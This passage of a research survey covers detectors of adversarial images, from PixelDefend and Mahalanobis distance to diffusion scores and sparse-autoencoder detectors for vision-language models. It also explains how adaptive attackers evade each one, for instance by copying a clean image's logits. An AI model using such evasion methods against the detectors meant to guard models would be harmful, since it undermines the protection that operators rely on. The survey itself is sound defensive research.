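The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, an image that is more probable than only 499 of them has a p-value of about 0.01. A defender who flags every image with a p-value below 0.01 should wrongly flag about 1% of clean images. This rate is not strictly guaranteed if PixelCNN assigns higher probability to its training images than to other clean images. Song and colleagues found that the p-values of clean test images were close to uniform, so the effect was small.

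They then changed CIFAR-10 test images by up to 8 of the 255 brightness levels, using four attacks and plain random noise. The likelihoods that PixelCNN assigned to the images fell systematically, although it had not been trained on adversarial examples and had no access to the classifier. The fall was clearest for the methods that make larger changes.

Random noise also lowered the likelihood, though it reduced the classifier's accuracy far less. PixelCNN was therefore detecting noise in general rather than anything specific to fooling a classifier. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, and independent changes to each pixel disrupt this pattern. An attacker who knows about the detector can use gradients to look for smoother perturbations, because $\log p_{\text{CNN}}$ is differentiable and fits into the joint objective as the suspicion score.

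PixelDefend also corrects images by moving them towards more probable ones. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attacked this step and reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at a perturbation budget of 0.031, compared with the 46% originally claimed. They didn't attack the p-value test, so their result doesn't show how easily an attacker could evade it.

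### Why a high likelihood can mislead

A one-sided likelihood test assumes that probable images are normal. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) found a counterexample. They trained several kinds of generative model, including PixelCNN, on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, and then tested them on photographs of house numbers from another dataset, SVHN. The models assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own test images.

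Part of the explanation is that high density and typicality are different things in high dimensions. Suppose each of an image's $d = 3{,}072$ values came independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The log density of an image $x$ would be

$$\log p(x) = -\frac{d}{2}\log 2\pi - \frac{1}{2}\|x\|^2$$

The densest point is $x = 0$, a uniform grey picture, where the density is about $10^{667}$ times that of a typical sample. But the squared distance from the origin, $\|x\|^2$, averages 3,072 with a standard deviation of only about 78, so nearly every sample lies between 53 and 58 units from the origin, and none will ever look like the grey picture. The probability of landing in a region depends on its density times its volume, and the region around the origin has almost no volume compared with the thin shell where the samples lie, which statisticians call the typical set.

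PixelDefend's test would give the grey picture a p-value of 1, the best possible. A better model wouldn't help, because the density in this example is already exact. The house numbers seem to be a milder case. They are smoother and less varied than CIFAR-10 photographs, with a similar average colour, so they lie closer to the centre of the distribution.

Density also depends on how one records the image. If one replaces each Gaussian value with its percentile, every image has the same density, even though the same images occur just as often as before. There is no reason to expect a property that changes with the way one records an image to distinguish adversarial examples from other images.

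To fix this, Nalisnick and colleagues proposed a typicality test later in 2019 that flags images whose likelihood is either too high or too low. The test would reject the grey picture, but in the Gaussian example it would accept a grey picture with one value raised to 55.4. Likelihood in that example depends only on an image's distance from the origin, not on its direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the altered picture is at the right distance.

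This is consistent with Song and colleagues' finding that ordinary attacks lower the likelihood. The anomaly matters once the attacker knows about the test, because slightly smoothing another part of the image can offset the likelihood lost to the perturbation and make the total look normal.

### Discriminators and three GAN statistics

A generative adversarial network (GAN) can score images without computing a likelihood. Its generator turns random numbers into images, and its discriminator learns to tell these images from real ones. The discriminator's output can serve as a detection score. *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging an Entire GAN* (2018) suggests setting the threshold at the average score of adversarial examples made with any one attack, on the theory that different attacks produce images in the same region. This is a strange choice because, if the scores are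 spread evenly around their average, the detector will miss half of the examples used to set the threshold. Setting the threshold this way also does not control the false-positive rate.

Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2021), in *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, used a GAN to model clean images separately for each class. Their detector computes three statistics from the generator and the discriminator, given the class that the classifier predicted. An altered photograph of a cat that the classifier labels a dog may look normal among images in general but unusual among images of dogs. They reported better detection than earlier methods across several attacks, and found that attacks were harder to detect from features nearer the classifier's output. However, both parts of a GAN are differentiable, so an attacker who has them can optimize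 an image to fool the classifier and evade all three statistics at once.

### Classifying with Bayes' rule

In all of these defences, the generative model and the classifier are separate networks. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, saw this as a weakness, because the two may rely on different features, and a generative model can't notice an attack that exploits something only the classifier responds to. They used one model for both jobs. A generative classifier learns how probable an image is together with each class, $p(x, y)$, and obtains the label from Bayes' rule:

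$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x, y)}{\sum_{c} p(x, c)}$$

An ordinary classifier produces only $p(y \mid x)$, which has to sum to 1 over the classes even for an image of pure noise. A generative classifier also computes $p(x)$ and can reject an image when $-\log p(x)$ exceeds a threshold. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma's second test uses $\log p(x, \hat y)$ for the predicted class $\hat y$. If an attack makes a perfect model label a cat as "dog", either the image is truly ambiguous or its joint probability with "dog" is unusually low.

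Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, used an approach called analysis by synthesis. They trained a separate generative model for each digit. To classify an image, the system searches each model for the version of its digit that best fits the image, then compares the ten fits. Many of the adversarial examples they found against it also looked ambiguous to people, as one would want from a robust classifier.

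In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained robust generative classifiers on MNIST digits, but the robustness broke down completely on CIFAR-10. They also proved that even a nearly optimal generative classifier is not guaranteed to detect adversarial examples.

A simple construction shows how a model can be nearly optimal and still useless for detection. Let $p$ be the true distribution and let $r$ be a distribution over images that the defender would want to reject. Now consider the model

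$$q(x) = 0.99\,p(x) + 0.01\,r(x)$$

To encode a clean image, $q$ needs at most 0.015 bits more than the true distribution, a negligible difference when a good model of CIFAR-10 needs about 9,000 bits per image. But if $r$ spreads its probability evenly over $2^{8000}$ images, $q$ encodes each of them in at most about 8,007 bits, so it assigns them higher probability than a typical clean image. Training on likelihood alone does almost nothing to prevent this.

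Counting bits this way also hurts classification. Nearly all of those 9,000 bits describe texture and background, while choosing among ten classes takes just over three bits, so a small error in modelling the background can easily outweigh the evidence about what the picture shows.

Also in 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke Li, Bradshaw and Sharma's defence in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. The paper circumvented thirteen defences in total, even though most of the papers proposing them had included adaptive attacks.

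### The expected perturbation score

Diffusion models, the basis of many current image generators, gave defenders a much better account of natural images. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images at many noise levels, and in doing so it estimates the gradient of the log density, $\nabla_x \log p_t(x)$, where $t$ is the noise level. This gradient is called the score, in a different sense from a detector's suspicion score. It points towards more probable images, and it tends to be longer for images in improbable regions. Earlier work on purification had used its length to tell adversarial images from clean ones. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score*, found that this depended too much on the choice of noise level, so they averaged over many levels:

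$$S(x) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim U(0,T)}\big[\nabla \log p_t(x_t)\big]$$

Here $x_t$ is the image after adding noise at level $t$. The averages cover only slight noise, the first 20 of 1,000 levels for CIFAR-10 and the first 50 for ImageNet. The detector then compares $S(x)$ with the corresponding vectors for a set of clean images, using MMD. Since the test image is a sample of one, most of the MMD formula is the same for every input. For an ordinary Gaussian kernel $k$, the only part that varies is

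$$-\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k\big(S(x_i), S(x)\big)$$

This is Feinman and colleagues' kernel density estimate with the sign reversed, applied to diffusion scores instead of a classifier's activations. Zhang and colleagues replaced the Gaussian kernel with one that includes a neural network, which they trained on 10,000 clean images and 20,000 adversarial ones made with the fast gradient sign method. The detector as a whole was therefore trained partly on adversarial images, although its diffusion model was trained only on clean data.

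They supported the method with a theorem for Gaussian data. If clean images have variance $\sigma_x^2$ in every direction, adding a perturbation $\varepsilon$ shifts the mean of $S$ by an amount of size

$$\mu_S = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma_t^2\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_t^2}\right]$$

where $\gamma_t$ is the factor by which the process shrinks the image and $\sigma_t$ is the size of the noise. This shows that a difference exists, but not that it's big enough to detect. Suppose pixel values from 0 to 1 had a standard deviation of 0.25, and the attack changed every one by 4/255. The squared length of a CIFAR-10 image, measured in standard deviations, would rise by about 12, while clean images vary by about 78. A detector using only the length would have an AUC of about 0.54. The theorem also applies equally to harmless noise of the same size. The excellent results on real images must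 come from structure that the Gaussian leaves out.

Those results, for a standard ImageNet classifier, include the following AUCs:

| Detector | PGD, budget 1/255 | PGD, budget 4/255 | AutoAttack, budget 1/255 | AutoAttack, budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density on activations | 0.817 | 0.972 | 0.854 | 0.932 |
| Length of the score at one noise level | 0.535 | 0.897 | 0.535 | 0.915 |
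| Length of the averaged score | 0.615 | 0.998 | 0.611 | 0.994 |
| Averaged score with trained kernel | 0.964 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |

At the smallest budget, the averaged score is of little use without the trained kernel. Applying the kernel to the raw images gave an AUC of only about 0.71 at a budget of 4/255, so the kernel isn't enough by itself either.

The detector also worked on CIFAR-10 when its diffusion model was trained on ImageNet, with AUCs between 0.966 and 0.999 at a budget of 2/255. This suggests that the score responds mainly to fine texture, which the two datasets share. Checking an ImageNet image took 2.4 seconds on one graphics card, compared with less than 0.07 seconds for the older detectors.

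AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks that Zhang and colleagues call adaptive, adapts to the classifier but uses no information about the detector. They also ran one test in which the attacker knew both, using PGD to increase the classifier's loss minus $\alpha$ times the detector's MMD score. With $\alpha = 0$, the attack fooled the CIFAR-10 classifier 96% of the time and the detector's AUC was 1.000. With $\alpha = 1$, the AUC fell to 0.915, but the attack fooled the classifier only 4% of the time. They concluded that making an image harder to detect also makes it less able to fool the classifier.

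The settings between these extremes matter more. At $\alpha = 0.00001$ the AUC had already fallen to 0.935, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the classifier was wrong there. They also don't give a bypass rate at a fixed false-positive rate. Their iterative attacks take five steps by default, which is very few for an attack that has to fool both the classifier and the detector. As with the dropout detector, a first adaptive attack can easily be too weak. A stronger test would run for hundreds of steps, average the gradient over several draws of the noise, and penalise the detector's score only while it is above the threshold.

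### Diffusion scores in 2025 and 2026

By 2026 the expected perturbation score had a poor reputation against informed attackers, though on thin evidence. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe it as vulnerable to adaptive attacks that use diffusion models, citing two earlier papers. One of their co-authors, Feng Liu, also worked on the original method. No well-known independent study seems to have attacked this detector and measured how often adversarial examples get past it, so both Zhang and colleagues' claim of robustness and the later criticism need better support.

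Attacks on related systems lend some support to the critics. *DiffDefense* (2023) replaced MagNet's autoencoder with a diffusion model and reported AUCs of at least 0.99 for reconstruction error against five attacks. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) examined detectors that use diffusion reconstruction to recognise AI-generated images. These detectors did well on unaltered test images but were highly vulnerable to an attacker with full access, who could compute gradients through the reconstruction and the detector together. An attacker could use the same method against a detector of adversarial examples.

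Attackers can also use diffusion models to generate adversarial images. *Detecting Adversarial Data using Perturbation Forgery* (2024) notes that even well-trained detectors struggle with adversarial images generated by GANs or diffusion models. Such images needn't contain the pixel-level noise that PixelCNN detected easily, and the attacker may be drawing them from much the same distribution that the defender uses to check them.

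The score can also help clean images instead of rejecting them. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) uses the score's length to choose how much noise to add to each image before a diffusion model cleans it. This relies on the same model withstanding attack, but *DiffBreak* (2024) argues that gradient attacks on purification in effect take control of the diffusion model.

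## Measuring distance from clean data inside the network, 2018 to 2026

A generative model has to account for every pixel, although most pixels have little to do with what a picture shows. The hidden layers of a trained classifier discard much of that detail. In 2017, Feinman and colleagues estimated the density of clean data in those layers. Carlini and Wagner broke their detector, but many researchers kept the idea and looked for better ways to measure how far an input's activations lie from those of clean images.

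### From pixels to activations

Euclidean distance between raw images is a poor measure of whether they show the same thing. Shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel can change it more, by this measure, than an adversarial perturbation does. In the later layers of a classifier, clean images of the same class tend to lie close together, because the network is trained to separate the classes. These layers are also often smaller than the image, which makes it easier to estimate where clean data lie. The last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network might have 512 values, compared with 3,072 in the image.

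An attack also has to change the activations substantially somewhere in the network, because it starts as an invisible change to the pixels and ends as a different label. An altered picture of a cat may be labeled "dog" but produce activations unlike those from any picture of a real dog.

But an attacker who has the network can also exploit this growth, using tiny changes to the pixels to try to move the activations to a chosen place. Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples*, note that even a small perturbation can make an adversarial example indistinguishable from the target class in the last layer.

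### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, looked at how an input's neighbours are spaced rather than just how close they are. If points fill an $m$-dimensional space evenly, the number within a distance $r$ of an input grows as $r^m$. One can therefore estimate $m$ from the distances. Let $r_i(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to its $i$-th nearest neighbour in a sample of clean images, measured in the activations of one layer. With $k$ neighbours, $i/k$ is roughly $(r_i/r_k)^m$. Taking logarithms and averaging over $i$ gives about $-1$ on the left when $k$ is large, so

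$$\widehat{\text{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i(x)}{r_k(x)}\right)^{-1}$$

If an input has four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the estimate is 1.7. If the distances are 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, the estimate is 12.5. The second input has no close neighbours, and all four are about equally far away, which is typical of high-dimensional space.

Like Feinman and colleagues, Ma and colleagues assumed that an attack pushes an image off the surface where clean images lie. The image would then be in a region with many more directions, so its estimated local dimension should be higher. They computed this estimate at each layer and trained a logistic regression on the results for both clean images and adversarial examples.

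### Mahalanobis distance

Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, modelled each class as a Gaussian. Let $f(x)$ be the activations of one layer and $\hat\mu_c$ their average over the training images of class $c$. All the classes share one covariance matrix, which records how much activations vary around their class mean:

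$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\big(f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\big)\big(f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\big)^\top$$

The suspicion score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

$$s(x) = \min_c \,\big(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\big)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1}\big(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\big)$$

The inverse covariance scales each deviation from the mean by the usual spread in that direction. A deviation of five units is ordinary in a direction where clean images typically vary by five, but very suspicious where they typically vary by one. Lee and colleagues computed the distance at several layers and combined the results with a logistic regression.

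A small example shows what an informed attacker can do. Suppose a layer has only two activations, and clean inputs come from two Gaussian classes, A with mean $(0,0)$ and B with mean $(4,0)$. Both have identity covariance, so Mahalanobis distance is ordinary distance. The detector scores an input by its squared distance to the nearest mean and rejects it if the score is above 9. The chance that a clean point lies more than 3 from its own mean is $e^{-9/2}$, or about 1.1%. The detector rejects somewhat fewer clean points, because some of these land within 3 of the other mean.

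The attacker wants to turn an A into a B. An attack that only maximises the classifier's loss continues past the boundary to $(8,1)$. Its squared distance from B's mean is $4^2+1^2=17$, so the detector rejects it. An informed attacker stops at $(3.5,0)$, where the squared distance is only 0.25, and the detector accepts the input. About 88% of genuine Bs lie further from B's mean than this adversarial example.

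On the straight line between the two means, the score never exceeds 4, so the detector accepts every point. If the means were 10 units apart, it would reject every point on that line between 3 and 7 units from A's mean. To turn an average A into an accepted B, the attacker would have to move it 7 units instead of just over 5. The detector would therefore force the attacker to make a larger change without preventing the attack, much as kernel density did on MNIST. In a real network, the attacker controls pixels rather than activations, so one has to run the attack to find out which activations the attacker can produce.

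### Rejecting on the evidence of several layers

Sotgiu and colleagues checked three layers, hoping an attacker would find it harder to imitate the target class in all of them at once. Their method, deep neural rejection, requires no adversarial examples for training. It trains a support vector machine (SVM) on each layer and another that combines their outputs into a score for each class. The SVMs use a kernel that falls with distance, so a class's score drops as an input moves away from that class's training data. The system rejects an input if no class scores above a threshold, which the researchers set to reject 10% of clean images.

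They then attacked their own defence with full knowledge of it, by solving

$$\min_{x'} \; s_y(x') - \max_{j\notin\{0,\,y\}} s_j(x') \quad \text{subject to } \|x'-x\|_2\le\epsilon$$

where $y$ is the true class and 0 stands for rejection. The attack needs no separate penalty for the detector, because the same scores determine both the label and the rejection. Once a wrong class has the highest score and is above the threshold, the image has passed.

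On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the rejection rate rose with the size of the perturbation at first, then fell as the adversarial images moved in among the clean data, and the defence failed at larger perturbations. Using three layers worked slightly better than using only the last one, mainly because the system was more accurate on the images it accepted. Sotgiu and colleagues count every rejection of a perturbed image as a success, so the 10% of clean images that the system rejects affect only the result without an attack. Under the robust risk with detection, those rejections would count as failures at every perturbation size.

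### Too far from one class and too close to another

Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2017), in *When Not to Classify*, also estimated densities in the hidden layers, but compared two classes. If an attack turns a cat into a "dog" with a small change, the activations may be unusual for a dog and still suspiciously normal for a cat. The defender doesn't know the original class but can guess it. Let $z$ be the activations, $t$ the class that the network predicts, and $u$ the other class under which $z$ is most probable. Their method, anomaly detection of attacks (ADA), computes

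$$P_t \log\frac{P_t}{Q_t} + P_u \log\frac{P_u}{Q_u}$$

Here $P$ contains the densities of $z$ under the two classes and $Q$ contains the network's probabilities for those classes, each rescaled to sum to 1. The result is large when the density model and the network give high probability to different classes.

In the two-class example, suppose an attack stops just past the boundary at $(2.1,0)$ and the network assigns B a probability of 99%. The Mahalanobis detector accepts the input with a score of 3.61. The density model assigns B a probability of only 60%, so ADA's score is 1.18. If the attacker continues to $(3.5,0)$ and the network's probability stays at 99%, ADA's score falls to 0.004. Comparing the two probabilities therefore helps against attacks that stop early, but not against those that reach the middle of the target class.

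The full method models three layers and takes the highest score among them. It uses no adversarial examples for training. Miller and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with Carlini and Wagner's attack, which targeted the classifier but not the detector. The AUC was 0.91, and ADA caught 81% of the attacks at a 12% false-positive rate. Metzen and colleagues' detector had caught as many at a 28% false-positive rate, although on a different network. But 12% is far too high for most systems where attacks are rare. False alarms were also more common on images that the classifier already got wrong, of which ADA flagged 19%.

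### Attacks on distance scores

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality in their 2018 paper on obfuscated gradients. Without using any information about the detector, they made adversarial examples that the classifier labelled with high confidence, and the detector accepted nearly all of them. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 5% at a perturbation budget of 0.031. This presumably worked because such examples lie deeper among the target class's data than ones that barely cross the boundary, so they have close neighbours there.

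Some researchers also hoped to use out-of-distribution detectors, which flag kinds of input absent from the training data, such as a house number given to an animal classifier. An adversarially altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so there is no strong reason to expect these detectors to flag it. OpenMax, one of the older methods, measures how far an input's activations lie from the class mean. Miller and colleagues tested it against the fast gradient sign method on CIFAR-10. Although they tuned it with 137 labelled adversarial images, it did worse than both ADA and a detector that checks whether blurring changes the label.

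Out-of-distribution detectors are easy to attack. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Powerful Near Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that small, targeted pixel changes could make a detector classify an out-of-distribution image as in-distribution, or the reverse. He found this weakness in several scores, including Mahalanobis distance, and in detectors based on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. One variant of Mahalanobis distance was more robust than the other scores, and combining several detectors helped, but neither removed the vulnerability.

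### Would a real attacker know the detector?

Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, object to the demand that a detector withstand fully informed attackers. Such an attacker knows the classifier, the detector and even the threshold, while the defender knows nothing about the attack. It may be impossible for any detector to withstand an attacker with this advantage. Miller et al. argue that in a security-sensitive system, an attacker could get this much information only from a well-placed insider. Organisations have other defences against insiders, such as restricting access to information and watching for suspicious behaviour, and it isn't reasonable to expect an anomaly detector to defend against them.

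They consider it much more plausible that an attacker knows the classifier than the detector. People often know which kind of classifier works best for a task, and an attacker can copy one by sending it queries and recording the labels. There may be no similar way to copy a detector, since there are many designs and the operator can avoid revealing when it has raised an alarm. An attacker also risks being caught while copying the classifier. On CIFAR-10, a version of ADA that scores batches of queries detected one copying method with an AUC above 0.97 before the copy was good enough for a strong attack. A defender can also run several detectors and pick one at random for each input, so that even an insider can't predict which one will be used.

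Their other main argument is that stronger attacks are easier to spot. A larger perturbation is more likely to fool the classifier but also more likely to look abnormal, so the share of attempts that fool the classifier without being detected should peak at some intermediate strength. Against ADA on CIFAR-10, that share peaked at about 13% for an attacker who knew only the classifier, although the 2017 paper gives 19% at a 12% false-positive rate. For a fully informed attacker, the peak was about 25% at a 14% false-positive rate. Making one adversarial image with the ordinary attack also took far longer than checking an image, at an average of 0.72 seconds compared with about 0.001 seconds.

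Miller and colleagues reasonably point out that many ordinary attackers won't know which detector they face. Stopping most of their attempts is useful even if an expert could get through. Detection can also matter more than a correct label. When the attacker both supplies the image and receives the answer, a correct classification helps no honest person, but the operator still benefits from knowing about the attack.

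Research on attacks that transfer between models supports their claim about classifiers. In their own experiment on CIFAR-100, adversarial images made on a copied network fooled the original more than 80% of the time when the attacker accepted any wrong label, and 56% of the time when the attacker wanted a particular one.

They add that no one has shown that a substitute detector works as well for the attacker. But Carlini and Wagner had provided evidence of this in 2017, when their attacks using substitutes also beat the outlier-class detector, the dropout detector and MagNet. Carlini and Wagner knew the type of defence in each case, so hiding the type as well might help. Even so, local intrinsic dimensionality failed against an attack that used no information about the detector, and Miller and colleagues acknowledge that Carlini and Wagner's attack had beaten many other detectors in the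 same way.

It is hard to conceal a detector's decisions. For example, if a system controls access to a building, an attacker it rejects can tell because the door stays locked, and can try again with another image. Picking a detector at random helps only if the attacker can't find one image that passes every detector.

The peak in the success rate reflects the attack as much as the detector. A larger budget still permits every smaller perturbation, so an attacker who searches well can't do worse as the budget grows. Sotgiu and colleagues make the related point that every defence must fail once the attacker may change an image enough to replace it with one from another class. If accuracy under attack doesn't reach zero at very large perturbations, the attack has probably got stuck. The decline past the peak shows that an attack can overshoot, as the one that landed at $(8,1)$ did, whereas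 an informed attacker would stop earlier.

Miller and colleagues' informed attack was also crude. It changed the image one value at a time, by 0.05, and kept each change that improved a joint objective covering the classifier and the detector. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, each step is about 13 of the 255 brightness levels, which is more than the maximum change of 8 levels allowed in many other tests. At one intermediate strength, fewer than 40% of attempts fooled even the classifier. An attack that followed the gradient in small steps would probably succeed more than 25% of the time, though 25% may already be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

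### Response profiles of vision-language models

Many newer detectors protect vision-language models, which process images together with text. One such model, CLIP, turns images and captions into vectors in the same space. It can classify a picture without further training by finding the most similar caption in a list such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a ship". Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, compared each picture with a fixed set of general phrases instead of the class names. They expected that an attack that changes which caption matches best would also disturb the picture's similarities to these phrases.

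They summarised the similarities in 43 numbers. Two of these are Mahalanobis distances, which measure how unusual the similarities are within the two groups of phrases that match the picture best. Others measure whether related phrases get similar responses, and how much the responses change when the picture is slightly shifted or blurred or its contrast is altered. A small neural network, trained on clean and adversarial images, turns the 43 numbers into a score. CLIP stays unchanged. Checking a picture takes about 29 milliseconds, compared with 6 for simpler scores, because CLIP must process four versions of it.

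Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested detectors on three datasets, three CLIP-style models and five attacks. When they trained a separate detector for each attack, the AUC ranged from 0.91 to more than 0.99. Detectors trained only on projected gradient descent (PGD) had an AUC of at least 0.90 on the other attacks. The classifier's confidence was a much less reliable detection score. Its AUC against Carlini and Wagner's attack was 0.58 for one model on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, but almost 1 on another dataset.

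They also ran attacks that took the detector into account, generating new adversarial examples for each detector they compared. The table shows the average AUC over three attacks:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.692 | 0.738 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.693 | 0.732 |
| Kernel density | 0.689 | 0.752 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 0.656 | 0.648 |
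| Response profile | 0.793 | 0.838 |

The response profile did best on both datasets, but its performance was still far below the earlier results. An AUC of 0.79 could mean very little protection. If the scores of clean and adversarial images followed two bell curves of equal width, the detector would catch only about 12% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. The comparison also assumes that the attacks suited each detector equally well. The response profile selects the largest few values at several steps, which can make gradients less useful, so part of its lead may come from being harder to optimise against.

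### Sparse features and unfamiliar images

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes SAEgis, an attack detector for models that answer questions about images. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a layer's activations using only a few features at a time from a large set. The researchers inserted sparse autoencoders with 32,768 features into Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open vision-language model, and trained them on ordinary images. At most 64 features could be active for each small piece of an image.

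The autoencoder's reconstruction error hardly differed between clean and adversarial images, unlike in MagNet, where adversarial images are rebuilt badly. SAEgis instead uses the 256 features whose activity rose most under attack in a set of 100 adversarial images. It counts how many of these features are active in each piece of a new image and flags the image if the average count is too high. The threshold comes from clean images alone, with a target false-positive rate of 2%, but the choice of features depends on known attacks.

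The test sets were half clean and half adversarial, and the main measure was F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flagged inputs that are attacks. A version of SAEgis that averages the counts from three layers had a mean F1 of 97.3% when the test images came from the same dataset as the images used to set it up. When the test images came from a different dataset, such as medical scans instead of everyday photographs, its mean F1 fell to 94.4%, while that of a similar detector using the ordinary activations fell from 98.0% to 82.2%.

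Using several layers helped most when the attack changed. On one dataset, with features chosen using an older attack, a detector that used a single late layer caught 35% of the images made with a newer attack, while the three-layer version caught 99%. Low-level features from the image encoder's first layer were much more consistent across attacks than those from the late layer.

But the false-positive rate depended on the clean images. When the researchers set up the three-layer detector on medical images and tested it on natural ones, it caught every image from one of the newer attacks, but only 84% of the images it flagged were adversarial. With equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, this means it flagged about 19% of the clean ones, rather than 2%.

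The evaluation included no attack designed to evade SAEgis. All three attacks were general methods for fooling vision-language models, and they work without access to the target. According to *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs*, Zhao and colleagues reported in 2026 that attacks of this kind had success rates close to 100% on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attacker who had the autoencoders could compute the gradients of the 256 features and add a penalty for activating them.

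## The 2020 re-evaluation and detectors trained against their attackers

By 2020, most researchers who proposed a defence had followed Carlini and Wagner's advice and attacked it themselves. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) put the share of defences tested against adaptive attacks at close to zero in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by the time they wrote. They chose thirteen recent defences from the main machine-learning conferences and broke all of them. Five of the thirteen detect or reject suspicious inputs.

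### Adding noise and watching the scores

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) proposed one of the five in *The Odds are Odd*. They noticed that an adversarial image lies far closer to its original than to any other image in the dataset. On CIFAR-10, the distance to the original was typically about a thirteenth of the distance to the nearest other image. Adding random noise to an adversarial image should therefore tend to push the network's scores back towards the true class, whereas adding it to a clean image should push them in no particular direction.

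Suppose the network labels an image $x$ as class $y$, and let $Z(x)_i$ be its raw score for class $i$. Roth and colleagues add random noise $\eta$ many times and measure how much it helps each other class $i$ against $y$:

$$g_{y,i}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\eta\big[Z(x+\eta)_i - Z(x+\eta)_y\big] - \big[Z(x)_i - Z(x)_y\big]$$

They standardise this number using its mean and spread on clean images and flag the input if the result passes a threshold for at least one $i$. The class that gains the most also serves as a guess at the correct label.

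With a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 and a perturbation budget of 8/255, the test flagged 99.1% of images made with projected gradient descent (PGD) and 0.2% of clean ones. Roth and colleagues also designed an attack against their own defence that averaged the classifier's loss over 100 noisy copies of the image, so that the wrong label would persist when noise was added. Detection fell to 71.4%, at a false-positive rate of 4.5%.

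Tramèr and colleagues saw why that attack fell short by splitting the statistic in two. It equals the predicted class's lead over class $i$ without noise, minus its average lead with noise. An image can therefore fail the test because noise hurts it, or because its lead was abnormally large to begin with. Some made-up numbers show the difference, with a threshold of 3:

| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Drop |
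|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Adversarial, barely past the decision boundary | 0.5 | −3 | 3.5 |
| Adversarial, made with PGD | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| Adversarial, PGD averaged over noise | 40 | 35 | 5 |
| Adversarial, scores copied from a clean image | 10 | 9 | 1 |

Roth and colleagues' own attack corresponds to the fourth row. It made the image robust to noise but still pushed the wrong class's score as high as it would go, which no clean image does. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked a clean image $x_t$ from another class and used PGD to copy its scores:

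$$\min_{x'} \; \|Z(x')-Z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

This always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the adversarial images. A stronger version of the detector, which used ten kinds of noise, caught only 10%, because each threshold had to be looser to keep the same false-positive rate across more tests. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged the new objective over noise, detection fell to 0%. The adversarial images looked more normal to the detector than clean images, some of which it still flagged. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran had independently published a very similar attack in *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019).

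An attacker can defeat many detectors by making an adversarial image produce activations like those of a clean image. If the activations at one layer matched exactly, every score computed from that layer onwards would be the same for both images. In practice, the match is only approximate, and the limit on the perturbation's size restricts how close it can get, but it was close enough to defeat Li, Bradshaw and Sharma's generative classifier on CIFAR-10 every time.

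### Near the boundary but robust to noise

*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) combines a noise test with a second test meant to catch attackers who beat the first. The detector rejects an image if Gaussian noise changes the classifier's output too much. It also attacks the incoming image and counts the gradient steps needed to change its label. Clean images need few steps, because nearly every photograph has an adversarial example close by. If an attacker pushes an image deep into the wrong class so that its label survives noise, changing the label again takes unusually many steps, which marks the image as suspicious.

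An image can be close to a decision boundary and still withstand noise. Suppose the boundary is flat and $3\sigma$ away, and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel value. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, and that part also has standard deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels there are. The noise therefore carries the image across the boundary only about 0.13% of the time, even though its total length in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is about $388\sigma$. An attacker who moves the image straight towards the boundary can always cross it with a step just over $3\sigma$ long.

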